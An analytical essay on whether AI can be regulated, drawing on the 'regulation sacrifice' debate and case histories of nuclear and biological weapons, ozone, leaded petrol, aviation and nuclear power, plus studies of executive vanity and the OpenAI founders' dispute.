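An AI company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that companies decide where to train according to "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Companies benefit from appearing likely to leave, but few places can supply the chips, skilled staff and large amounts of electricity they need. Still, if a government regulates only the training done on its territory, other countries can attract that training with looser rules, just as they can attract profits with lower taxes if it taxes only those booked domestically.

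Customers can't move as easily as companies can, so a rule on sales has more force. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected parts of the EU's AI Act to spread through both products and other countries' laws. They thought large American firms selling systems that the Act classed as high-risk were especially likely to change their products worldwide. Their conclusion was tentative and came before the Act passed, and the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

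AI rules would probably spread beyond the jurisdictions that set them when, as with carmakers' production lines, making one version is more practical than making two. Training a leading model is so expensive that a company would rather not train a separate one for each market. A rule about how developers train or test models could therefore, in effect, apply everywhere. Companies can more easily vary filters and features by country, as Apple did with its app stores. They can also withhold a product from a market. In 2024 Meta withheld its models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing uncertainty about the bloc's rules.

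A sales rule does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally or one that a government builds for its armed forces, and it cannot protect people at home from an accident abroad. To address these dangers, countries would have to regulate the developer itself. They could follow the example of the minimum tax by refusing to admit any product from a developer that had skipped agreed safety tests on any of its models, wherever it trained them. A developer that wanted to sell in those countries could not then avoid the tests by moving abroad. But the minimum tax also shows that a powerful country may demand an exemption, and many of the leading AI developers are American.

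### Whether a country must give up safety rules to win

Some politicians and companies argue that safety rules would let a rival nation take the lead in AI. In Abiri's account, Senator Ted Cruz said that America should beat China through innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules, and Google asked for a national law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Under similar pressure, Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI in 2023 but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

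Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if an early lead lasts, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

On the first, he cites figures showing that Chinese models caught up quickly. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. This happened even though America had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI. The test scores are weaker evidence than they look, because gaps shrink on any test once both sides approach full marks. The figures also stop in early 2025.

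If a follower can catch up within a year or so, so can a country that falls behind because of its safety rules. This would not hold if the leader could shut rivals out permanently, or if its lead widened because AI sped up AI research. Abiri's figures can't rule out either possibility, since they come from a period when neither had happened.

Abiri's evidence on delay is mixed. He points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that its regulators held back a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu for about six months, so America's main rival is developing AI under rules. He also notes that the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. This shows that regulators can become faster, but they did so partly because drug companies began paying fees to fund more reviewers, and review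 is only a small part of a drug's development time. He himself cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank reforms cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

Some rules slow developers much more than others. A single 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead. If each generation of AI takes six months to develop, repeating the wait before every generation would, at worst, stretch that to nine months and cut the pace by a third, so an unregulated rival would close a six-month lead in 18 months. Reporting serious incidents would hardly slow a developer. Supporters of the bargain are therefore right about some rules, but their argument does not justify dropping all of them.

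Abiri's third point is strongest when applied to rules that protect a country whatever its rivals do. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for a domestic terrorist to obtain a dangerous virus, even if China does nothing, and dropping the screening would not noticeably speed up American AI development. He also argues that if capabilities spread within months, a country that rushes to build a dangerous one will soon face others who have it.

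Abiri's case is weaker for rules that deliberately slow the most advanced research. As in Tan's model, a country that slows down while its rival carries on loses its lead and still suffers any shared disaster. Abiri is right that both countries would be safer if neither raced, but each would need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

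## Case histories of dangerous technologies

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed giving up the atomic bomb, but they failed to agree on a way to check on each other. The longest of the six case histories begins with that failure. The six cover two kinds of weapon, two pollutants and two industries. For each, we ask who knew of the danger and when, who gained from delay, what rule governments made, whether anyone could detect violations, and what followed.

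### Nuclear weapons

The first warnings came from people who were building the atomic bomb. In June 1945, a month before the first test, scientists led by James Franck told the American government that using the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race.

In early 1946 a group under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would own all the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant, the group did not think inspection and policing were a good way to control the bomb. If the authority owned every mine and enrichment plant, any plant in a government's hands would be a breach, and inspectors wouldn't have to guess what it was for. The group also wanted the authority to do advanced research because, according to Los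 Alamos National Laboratory, the group feared that an agency that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new threats.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Americans and the Soviets then disagreed about the order of controls and disarmament. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the Americans would reduce their arsenal in stages, each one only after the matching controls were working, while the Soviets wanted a ban on the bomb first. The American order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while America still had bombs, and the Soviet order would have required America to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building.

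A UN commission adopted the Baruch Plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan failed within weeks because it could not work without Soviet consent. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept developing nuclear weapons throughout the talks, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*. Better drafting might not have helped, since Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

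Governments had more success in limiting the number of states with nuclear weapons. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. Kennedy was warning about what would happen without a ban on nuclear tests, so his figures are not simply a failed forecast. That August, three governments signed a partial ban that still allowed underground tests.

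The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed five years later. Five nuclear states promised to work towards disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Nearly every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. International inspectors check the members' nuclear sites. At first they looked mainly at sites governments had declared, and missed a large secret programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections.

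The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed Taiwan and South Korea to end their weapons programmes. Bombs are also expensive, and enriching uranium takes large plants that are hard to hide. But South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil and joined as non-nuclear states. The treaty gave these four states a formal commitment to make, and gave their neighbours a way to check that they kept it. It has done much less to restrain governments that wanted the bomb for security or prestige and were willing to stay outside the treaty or leave it.

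Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) now find it hard to agree. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a joint statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international inspection. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had also dropped a call for new limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons. The failure is a sign of weakening support for the treaty, though it remains in force and no member has left over the dispute.

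No treaty now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The limits began in 1972, and the last treaty, New START, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Verification had failed years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the caps.

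Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if America did the same. Donald Trump did not accept, and wanted a new treaty that included China. An American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, since it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that China had about 620 of the world's 12,187 warheads in January 2026, while America and Russia held almost 86%.

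The total number of nuclear warheads is far below its peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s, but Kristensen and Korda find that it is still falling only because America and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year. When New START ended, so did the official declarations that outsiders relied on for their counts. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

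### Near-misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when a country came close to using one through error, misunderstanding or an escalating conflict. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape. The following June a faulty chip produced another false warning.

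In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches and reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had four submarines in the Atlantic. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) states that their officers had authority to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow.

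Lewis and colleagues conclude that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying the rules. That is troubling evidence about the institutions. However, in 1979 and 1980 American officers dismissed the warnings after checking them against other sensors, which is how a system with independent checks should work. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to decide whether to believe him.

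The number of nuclear incidents is uncertain. In a chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk, Bennett lists 12 cases in which leaders used, considered using or may have considered using nuclear weapons, and separately lists 13 close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation. Lewis and colleagues warn that their list may be incomplete because governments keep such incidents secret.

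Suppose each of the 13 listed incidents had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear use. The chance of getting through all of them would have been about 88%. At 5% each it would have been 51%, and at 10% about 25%. These chances are all high enough that decades without nuclear war can't rule out any of the three risk levels.

Armed forces have also judged for themselves how much risk was acceptable. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1955 US Army study that set the acceptable chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in the United States at one in 100,000 per year. For the smaller atomic bomb, the figure was one in 125. If that was also yearly, the chance of an accident over 50 years would be about one in three. No such accident has happened, but even at that rate the country would have had about a 57% chance of avoiding one from 1955 until now.

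### Biological weapons

Governments understood the danger of germ warfare by 1925, when they agreed in Geneva not to use it. In 1969 the United States gave up its own biological weapons, partly because its generals saw little use for them and partly because it did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, making and storing such weapons.

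The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government began to expand its programme in secret under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Former members of the programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

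In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The Soviet Union, one of the main sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, had violated it on an enormous scale for almost 20 years without penalty.

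Inspections might not have exposed the programme. A vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a weapons plant, and workers can quickly destroy a stock of germs and later regrow it from a small sample. The United States gave reasons like these in 2001, when it rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention after six years of talks. It also feared that inspections would reveal its drug companies' secrets and its own defence research. Other governments thought that imperfect inspections would still make cheating harder. The convention still has no inspectorate, but it may have helped by making these weapons shameful. No government now admits to having them, which also makes it hard to tell how many do.

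### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers had the most to gain from delay, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, called for more research and opposed new limits for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole.

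At first, the protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Its members met regularly to review the evidence, and within five years they had agreed to end production almost completely. They banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, a penalty Barrett thinks deterred free riders, and from 1990 they paid poorer members to switch. Every country has now joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

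The economics of controlling CFCs were unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the treaty model, America's benefit from its own restraint was therefore far greater than its cost. Chemical companies also expected to profit from substitutes, and DuPont supported international limits a year before the protocol. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree on a second phase-out in 2016.

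The protocol later survived a serious breach. Countries had reported almost no production of one of the gases, CFC-11, since 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the American government's atmospheric research agency, found that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. CFC-11 has no natural source, so the rise pointed to unreported production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and campaigners found Chinese factories using the gas to make insulating foam. China's government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to their earlier level. The breach took about six years to detect, which the ozone layer could tolerate but which would have been too long for a faster or less reversible danger.

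### Leaded petrol

People had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. When General Motors and its partners began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923, to stop engines from knocking, public health scientists objected almost at once. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and the makers suspended sales. The head of the US Public Health Service called a conference in 1925. A committee of experts then studied garage workers and drivers for a few months, found no good reason for a ban, and asked the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed, but the government did not continue the investigation.

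For the next 40 years most of the research came from a laboratory that the additive's makers paid for. Its director, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and is harmless below a certain level. He had found it in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, but they cooked and ate with lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson exposed Kehoe's mistake of assuming that common lead levels were natural. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

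American regulators began to cut lead in petrol in the 1970s. Carmakers helped, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they needed to meet new exhaust limits. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Poorer countries took longer. Innospec, one of the last makers of the additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

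A ban on leaded petrol would have been easy to enforce, because fuel could be tested at the pump. It was delayed because lead lowered the intelligence of millions of children by only a few points each, a loss no parent could trace to petrol. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Americans then living had lost 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, an average of between two and three per person.

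### Civil aviation

Flying has become very safe. Arnold Barnett, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculates that airline passengers' risk of dying each time they boarded a plane fell worldwide from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. A regulator must approve each new design before it carries passengers. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. Lewis and colleagues contrast this openness with the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Airlines and manufacturers also have a commercial reason to be careful, because a crash is immediate and public, and frightens customers away.

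The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness in this system. Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus and wanted a new version of its old 737 that pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. The plane had software that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and important officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't know. Boeing employees whom the agency had authorised to act on its behalf did much of the checking. Like Gujarat's auditors, they depended on the company whose work they judged. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

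In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. FAA analysts estimated that a fault in its software, if not fixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that, later than most other regulators.

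The planes were grounded for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on self-certification in 2020. Barnett's figure for 2018–22 includes both crashes and is still the best on record. Aviation regulators were therefore improving on average while they missed a fatal flaw in a new design. The industry could learn from the second crash because it killed 157 people rather than millions.

### Civilian nuclear power

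Critics of American nuclear regulation say that it did too much and that more people died as a result, whereas critics in the other cases mostly accuse regulators of doing too little.

Officials knew from the start that nuclear power was dangerous. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, and Congress capped the industry's liability the same year. An update in the mid-1960s put the figure as high as 45,000, but the commission did not release it until 1973. The commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power until Congress gave regulation to a separate agency in 1975. Regulators added many rules in the 1970s, and many more after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, and companies selling coal and gas benefited.

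The critics' case rests on the harm from the fuels people burned instead of using nuclear power. A widely used estimate, based mostly on European power stations, is that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, nearly all from air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including major accidents. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would kill nearly 200 people a year, and replacing 100 would kill almost 20,000. The World Health Organization and other UN bodies estimated that Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident, might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. On these figures, laxer rules would have had to cause about five accidents like Chernobyl every year to kill as many people as replacing 100 reactors with coal.

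Defenders of the regulators have two good replies. First, stricter rules explain only part of the decline. Many utilities cancelled reactors because growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973 and interest rates rose. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated in 2020 that safety requirements accounted for at least 30% of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987, but they also found large losses from poor productivity on site. Second, strict rules may have kept the industry alive, since an accident on Chernobyl's scale in America might have closed every reactor in the country. The thick containment building at Three Mile Island held in nearly all the radiation, while Chernobyl had no such building.

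Some of the nuclear regulator's rules probably did more harm than good, especially those that made builders redo work halfway through construction. We can't tell how many reactors the country would have built without the rules, or how many accidents the rules prevented. Coal smoke predictably killed many people, but those deaths were outside the regulator's responsibility, so its officials had little reason to weigh them.

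### What success depended on

| Case | Early warnings | Who gained by delay | Main rule | Could outsiders detect a breach? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945, from the bomb's builders | States seeking a military lead | NPT, 1968; US–Russian limits, 1972–2026 | Tests and missiles, yes; secret plants, sometimes | Nine nuclear states, and no binding US–Russian limits |
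| Biological weapons | By 1925, from governments | Secret military programmes | Convention of 1972 | Rarely | A vast Soviet programme |
| Ozone | 1974, from two chemists | CFC makers | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, by sampling the air | Near-total phase-out; one large breach, then recovery |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s, from health scientists | Makers of the additive | National bans, complete in 2021 | Yes, by testing fuel | Blood lead fell sharply, after a delay of 50 years |
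| Civil aviation | From the first crashes | Boeing, in the case of the 737 MAX | Approval of designs before use | Usually, except where the maker checked itself | Far fewer deaths, but 346 in two avoidable crashes |
| US nuclear power | 1957, from the government's own study | Reactor builders from lax rules; coal and gas from strict ones | Licensing by a separate agency from 1975 | Yes, by inspectors on site | No disaster, but few new reactors and more coal |

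Being able to detect breaches seems to matter most. The Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades on a treaty that had no inspections, while scientists caught the makers of CFC-11 from thousands of miles away. Detection also has to lead to consequences, as it did when China closed down the CFC-11 makers. This fits the review of treaty studies, which found that enforcement helped and transparency alone did not.

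CFCs and leaded petrol had few producers, which made the bans easy to enforce once governments had passed them. But it also meant that a handful of companies could pay for most of the research on lead and lobby together, which helped them put off a ban for half a century.

Cheap substitutes make producers more willing to accept regulation. DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it could hope to sell replacements, and carmakers turned against leaded gasoline when they needed catalytic converters, which lead damages. Nuclear weapons have no comparable replacement, though the American promise of protection was a kind of substitute for West Germany and Japan.

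Much of the contrast between aviation and lead comes from how early the harm appeared and how easy it was to trace. The ozone treaty is an exception, since governments acted before anyone could identify a single victim. They had satellite images of the ozone hole and a well-tested chemical theory, and such evidence may prompt governments to act just as an early accident does.

A new technology can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The most capable AI models have few makers, but outsiders can't easily see how they are used internally, no cheap substitute offers the same profit or military advantage, and the first accident might also be the worst. An engineered virus poses the same accident risk and is worse on almost every condition, since many laboratories could make one and inspectors might find no trace.

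### Hindsight and survival

Six cases can't establish which condition matters most. Four conditions that each hold or fail can combine in 16 ways, so several explanations will always fit a history this short. Writers also choose cases because they know the outcomes. A danger that a regulator quietly prevented leaves little to write about, and so does a useful product that nobody dared to develop.

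Whether a case counts as a success can also depend on when it is judged. In 1988, countries in the Montreal Protocol had promised only to halve production of gases that scientists already thought the world should abandon. An observer in 2012, when New START inspectors were working in both the United States and Russia, would have called nuclear arms control a success.

Survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a risk only by those who survived it, is a deeper problem. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone is either 0.1% or 2%, with both equally likely at first. A planet has about a 92% chance of lasting 80 years at the lower risk and a 20% chance at the higher one. An outside observer who saw the planet survive those 80 years could conclude that the lower risk was about 82% likely to be the true one. The planet's inhabitants can't draw that conclusion so easily,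 because they could only ever have observed survival. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Philosophers disagree about how much the inhabitants can conclude from their survival. Some say they can learn nothing from it, since they would have seen it whichever risk was real. Others use an example made famous by John Leslie, in which 50 marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. On this view, survival is some evidence of safety, though 80 years of it can't rule out even the 2% risk.

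A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed a great many people but left others alive to record it, so its absence is better evidence about the risk than the absence of a catastrophe that nobody would survive. For dangers that might leave no witnesses, near misses are more useful evidence, as they are for judging a regulator. But Lewis and colleagues point out that the officials responsible for nuclear errors are reluctant to discuss them.

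## Evidence on vanity, greed and other motives

Money explains much of the delay in regulating lead and CFCs, and company records show who stood to lose it. Vanity, rivalry and the wish for admiration are harder to document. Researchers have looked for evidence of them in photographs, speeches, memoirs and court exhibits, with mixed success.

### Vain chief executives

In 1997 Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick studied 106 large acquisitions to learn why companies often pay far more than the market price to buy other companies. They found that buyers tended to pay more when they had recently done well, when journalists had praised their chief executive, and when the chief executive scored high on a measure of self-importance. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and lost more where these signs of hubris were stronger. The link between hubris and overpayment was stronger where the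 chief executive chaired the board or insiders held many of its seats, so independent directors may limit the damage.

Hambrick and Arijit Chatterjee then tried to measure vanity in *It's all about me* (2007). They scored 111 chief executives of computer companies on the size of their photographs in annual reports, their prominence in press releases, how often they used words like "I" and "me" in interviews, and how much more they were paid than the next-highest-paid executive. High scorers changed strategy more, bought more and larger companies, and had bigger wins and bigger losses, but on average their companies did about as well as the others.

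An average like that may satisfy an investor who owns shares in many companies, but it is less reassuring when losses are irreversible. Suppose a cautious executive earns 5 every year, while a bold one has an equal chance each year of earning 30 or losing 20, so both average 5. If a single loss of 20 were fatal, the bold executive would have about a 3% chance of lasting five years (0.5^5).

The weak point of this research is how it measures narcissism. Chief executives rarely agree to take personality tests, so researchers rely on photographs and press releases, which a publicity department may have chosen. In one check, 601 people played the head of a large company online. They chose their photograph, their pay and the quotations in press releases, then took the standard questionnaire on narcissism. The correlation between their choices and their questionnaire scores was only 0.26, so either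 one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Among 97 German managing directors, the correlation was 0.15, which could easily be chance.

The players also scored as more narcissistic after the researchers told them that their company had done well. Success may therefore lead to large photographs regardless of the executive's character. The German directors, by contrast, scored higher after a bad year. In the measure's favour, financial analysts' ratings of 39 executives in the 2007 study largely matched it. But only six of 43 later studies that used this kind of measure showed that its parts were consistent enough with one another.

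Pavlína Honsová and two colleagues compared 124 studies and could not tell whether narcissistic chief executives help or harm their companies' performance, according to *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from the Prague University of Economics and Business. Honsová suggests the studies may conflict because nobody has an easy and reliable way to measure narcissism in top managers.

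*Narcissism and Leadership*, which pooled earlier studies, found that narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders but were no more or less effective once in the role. An advantage in selection can change the mix of people in charge. For example, if 20% of candidates are reckless and each is three times as likely as the others to win promotion, about 43% of leaders will be reckless.

Narcissistic leaders may also weaken the people around them. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024) estimated the narcissism of 12,791 American executives from their LinkedIn profiles. It found substantial but incomplete support for the predictions that narcissistic chief executives hire colleagues like themselves and lose more of their senior team. INSEAD Knowledge describes a study of 300 large companies in which narcissistic chief executives, identified by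 the photograph method, were less influenced by what their fellow directors had seen work elsewhere. An adviser whom the chief executive can ignore or replace is a weak check, so a board probably needs the power to block decisions as well as comment on them.

### National prestige and hawkish judgement

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1996 that security alone can't explain why states build nuclear weapons. In his account, France built its bomb largely because Charles de Gaulle and other leaders thought a great power should have one. Sagan asked why other European countries facing the same Soviet threat did not build one. The comparison is imperfect, because West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. Sagan attributed India's 1974 test mainly to domestic politics, since Indira Gandhi's government was unpopular at the time and the test increased its support.

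The desire for prestige can also lead a country to give up a weapon. In Sagan's view, nuclear weapons marked a country as a great power in the 1960s, but by the 1990s the Non-Proliferation Treaty had changed what counted as respectable. Ukraine could then gain standing by giving up its Soviet warheads, although it also received money and security assurances.

Jacques Hymans (2006) analysed speeches by the leaders of Argentina, Australia, France and India, and concluded that those who wanted nuclear weapons combined fear of a particular enemy with great pride in their own nation. Argentina's leaders had the pride, but they saw Brazil more as a rival than as a mortal enemy and never decided to build a weapon. The evidence is limited because it covers only four countries and relies on speeches, which are written for an audience. Still, if Hymans is right, the combination is uncommon, which would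 help explain why so few states have nuclear weapons.

Leaders can also misjudge a conflict without any wish for glory. In 2007, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon reviewed the known biases in human judgement and found that nearly all of them favoured hawks. People overrate their own side's chances and blame an opponent's hostility on character instead of circumstances. They also distrust an offer because of who made it. In one experiment, Jewish Israelis rated an Israeli peace proposal lower when told that Palestinians had written it.

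People also take risks to avoid a certain loss. Given a choice between a sure loss of $890 and a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most choose the gamble, although its average loss is $900. A leader who is losing a war or a race may gamble in the same way. Kahneman and Renshon did not claim that hawks are always wrong, and British hopes of satisfying Hitler in 1938 show that optimism can mislead doves too. Most of their evidence came from laboratory studies of individuals, whereas governments have advisers who can object. The bias against an opponent's offers is the most worrying for arms control, because every treaty starts as a proposal from one side.

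### Why the bomb's builders stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

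In a 1985 essay, Rotblat explained why his colleagues had stayed on the Manhattan Project. The most common reason they gave him was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. They thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no such qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

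Rotblat wrote this 40 years later, and as the man who left, he had reason to judge the others harshly. Many of them did not know in 1944 that the German effort had failed, but everyone knew of Germany's surrender in May 1945, and the work then sped up. Two scientists who stayed gave later accounts that support his. Richard Feynman said that he had joined because of the German danger and never reconsidered when it ended. Robert Wilson, who had organised a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's effect on civilisation, regretted not leaving and recalled that people there were not considering it at the time.

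Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave the people at Wilson's meeting a principled reason to continue the work. He argued that the world should know about the bomb before governments founded the United Nations, so that they could plan for it. Few of these motives were base, and none depended on wanting a nuclear arms race. Fear of a rival had started the project, and after that fear passed, curiosity, loyalty and habit were enough to keep it going. No rule required anyone to reconsider it.

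### The founders of OpenAI

In a May 2015 email, Sam Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Elon Musk and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Altman wrote that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year as a nonprofit. The email became public because Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued it in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying the charity's purpose by building a business on it.

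The founders soon feared each other as well. By September 2017 they were negotiating over a company that could raise more money, and Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that his terms could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks. They reminded him that they had founded OpenAI to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which they all feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create. In the same message they asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk answered that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying.

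Brockman's private journal, another exhibit, contains evidence of both greed and conscience. In 2017 he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion, but he also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had taken passages out of context. Both sides chose documents that helped them, so the record is a poor sample of what the founders thought. It does show that they told each other of these fears years before the lawsuit.

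The trial did not establish who was right. In May 2026, the jury decided after about 90 minutes that Musk had sued too late (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the jurors never reached the question of whether the founders had misused his donations or broken promises to him. Musk's charge that they "stole a charity" therefore remains an allegation, as does OpenAI's charge that he sued to sabotage a competitor, although Musk did found a rival AI company in 2023. Musk announced an appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) noted that an antitrust claim was still unresolved.

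OpenAI's defence is informative whether or not it was sincere. Its lawyers argued that it had to become more commercial because advanced AI requires billions of dollars of computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. They also said that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google. If so, both sides agreed that a charity could not keep up, though they disagreed bitterly about who should be in charge. They had founded OpenAI to keep AI out of the wrong hands, but competing with rivals they distrusted soon put pressure on its charitable structure.

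### Esteem as a restraint

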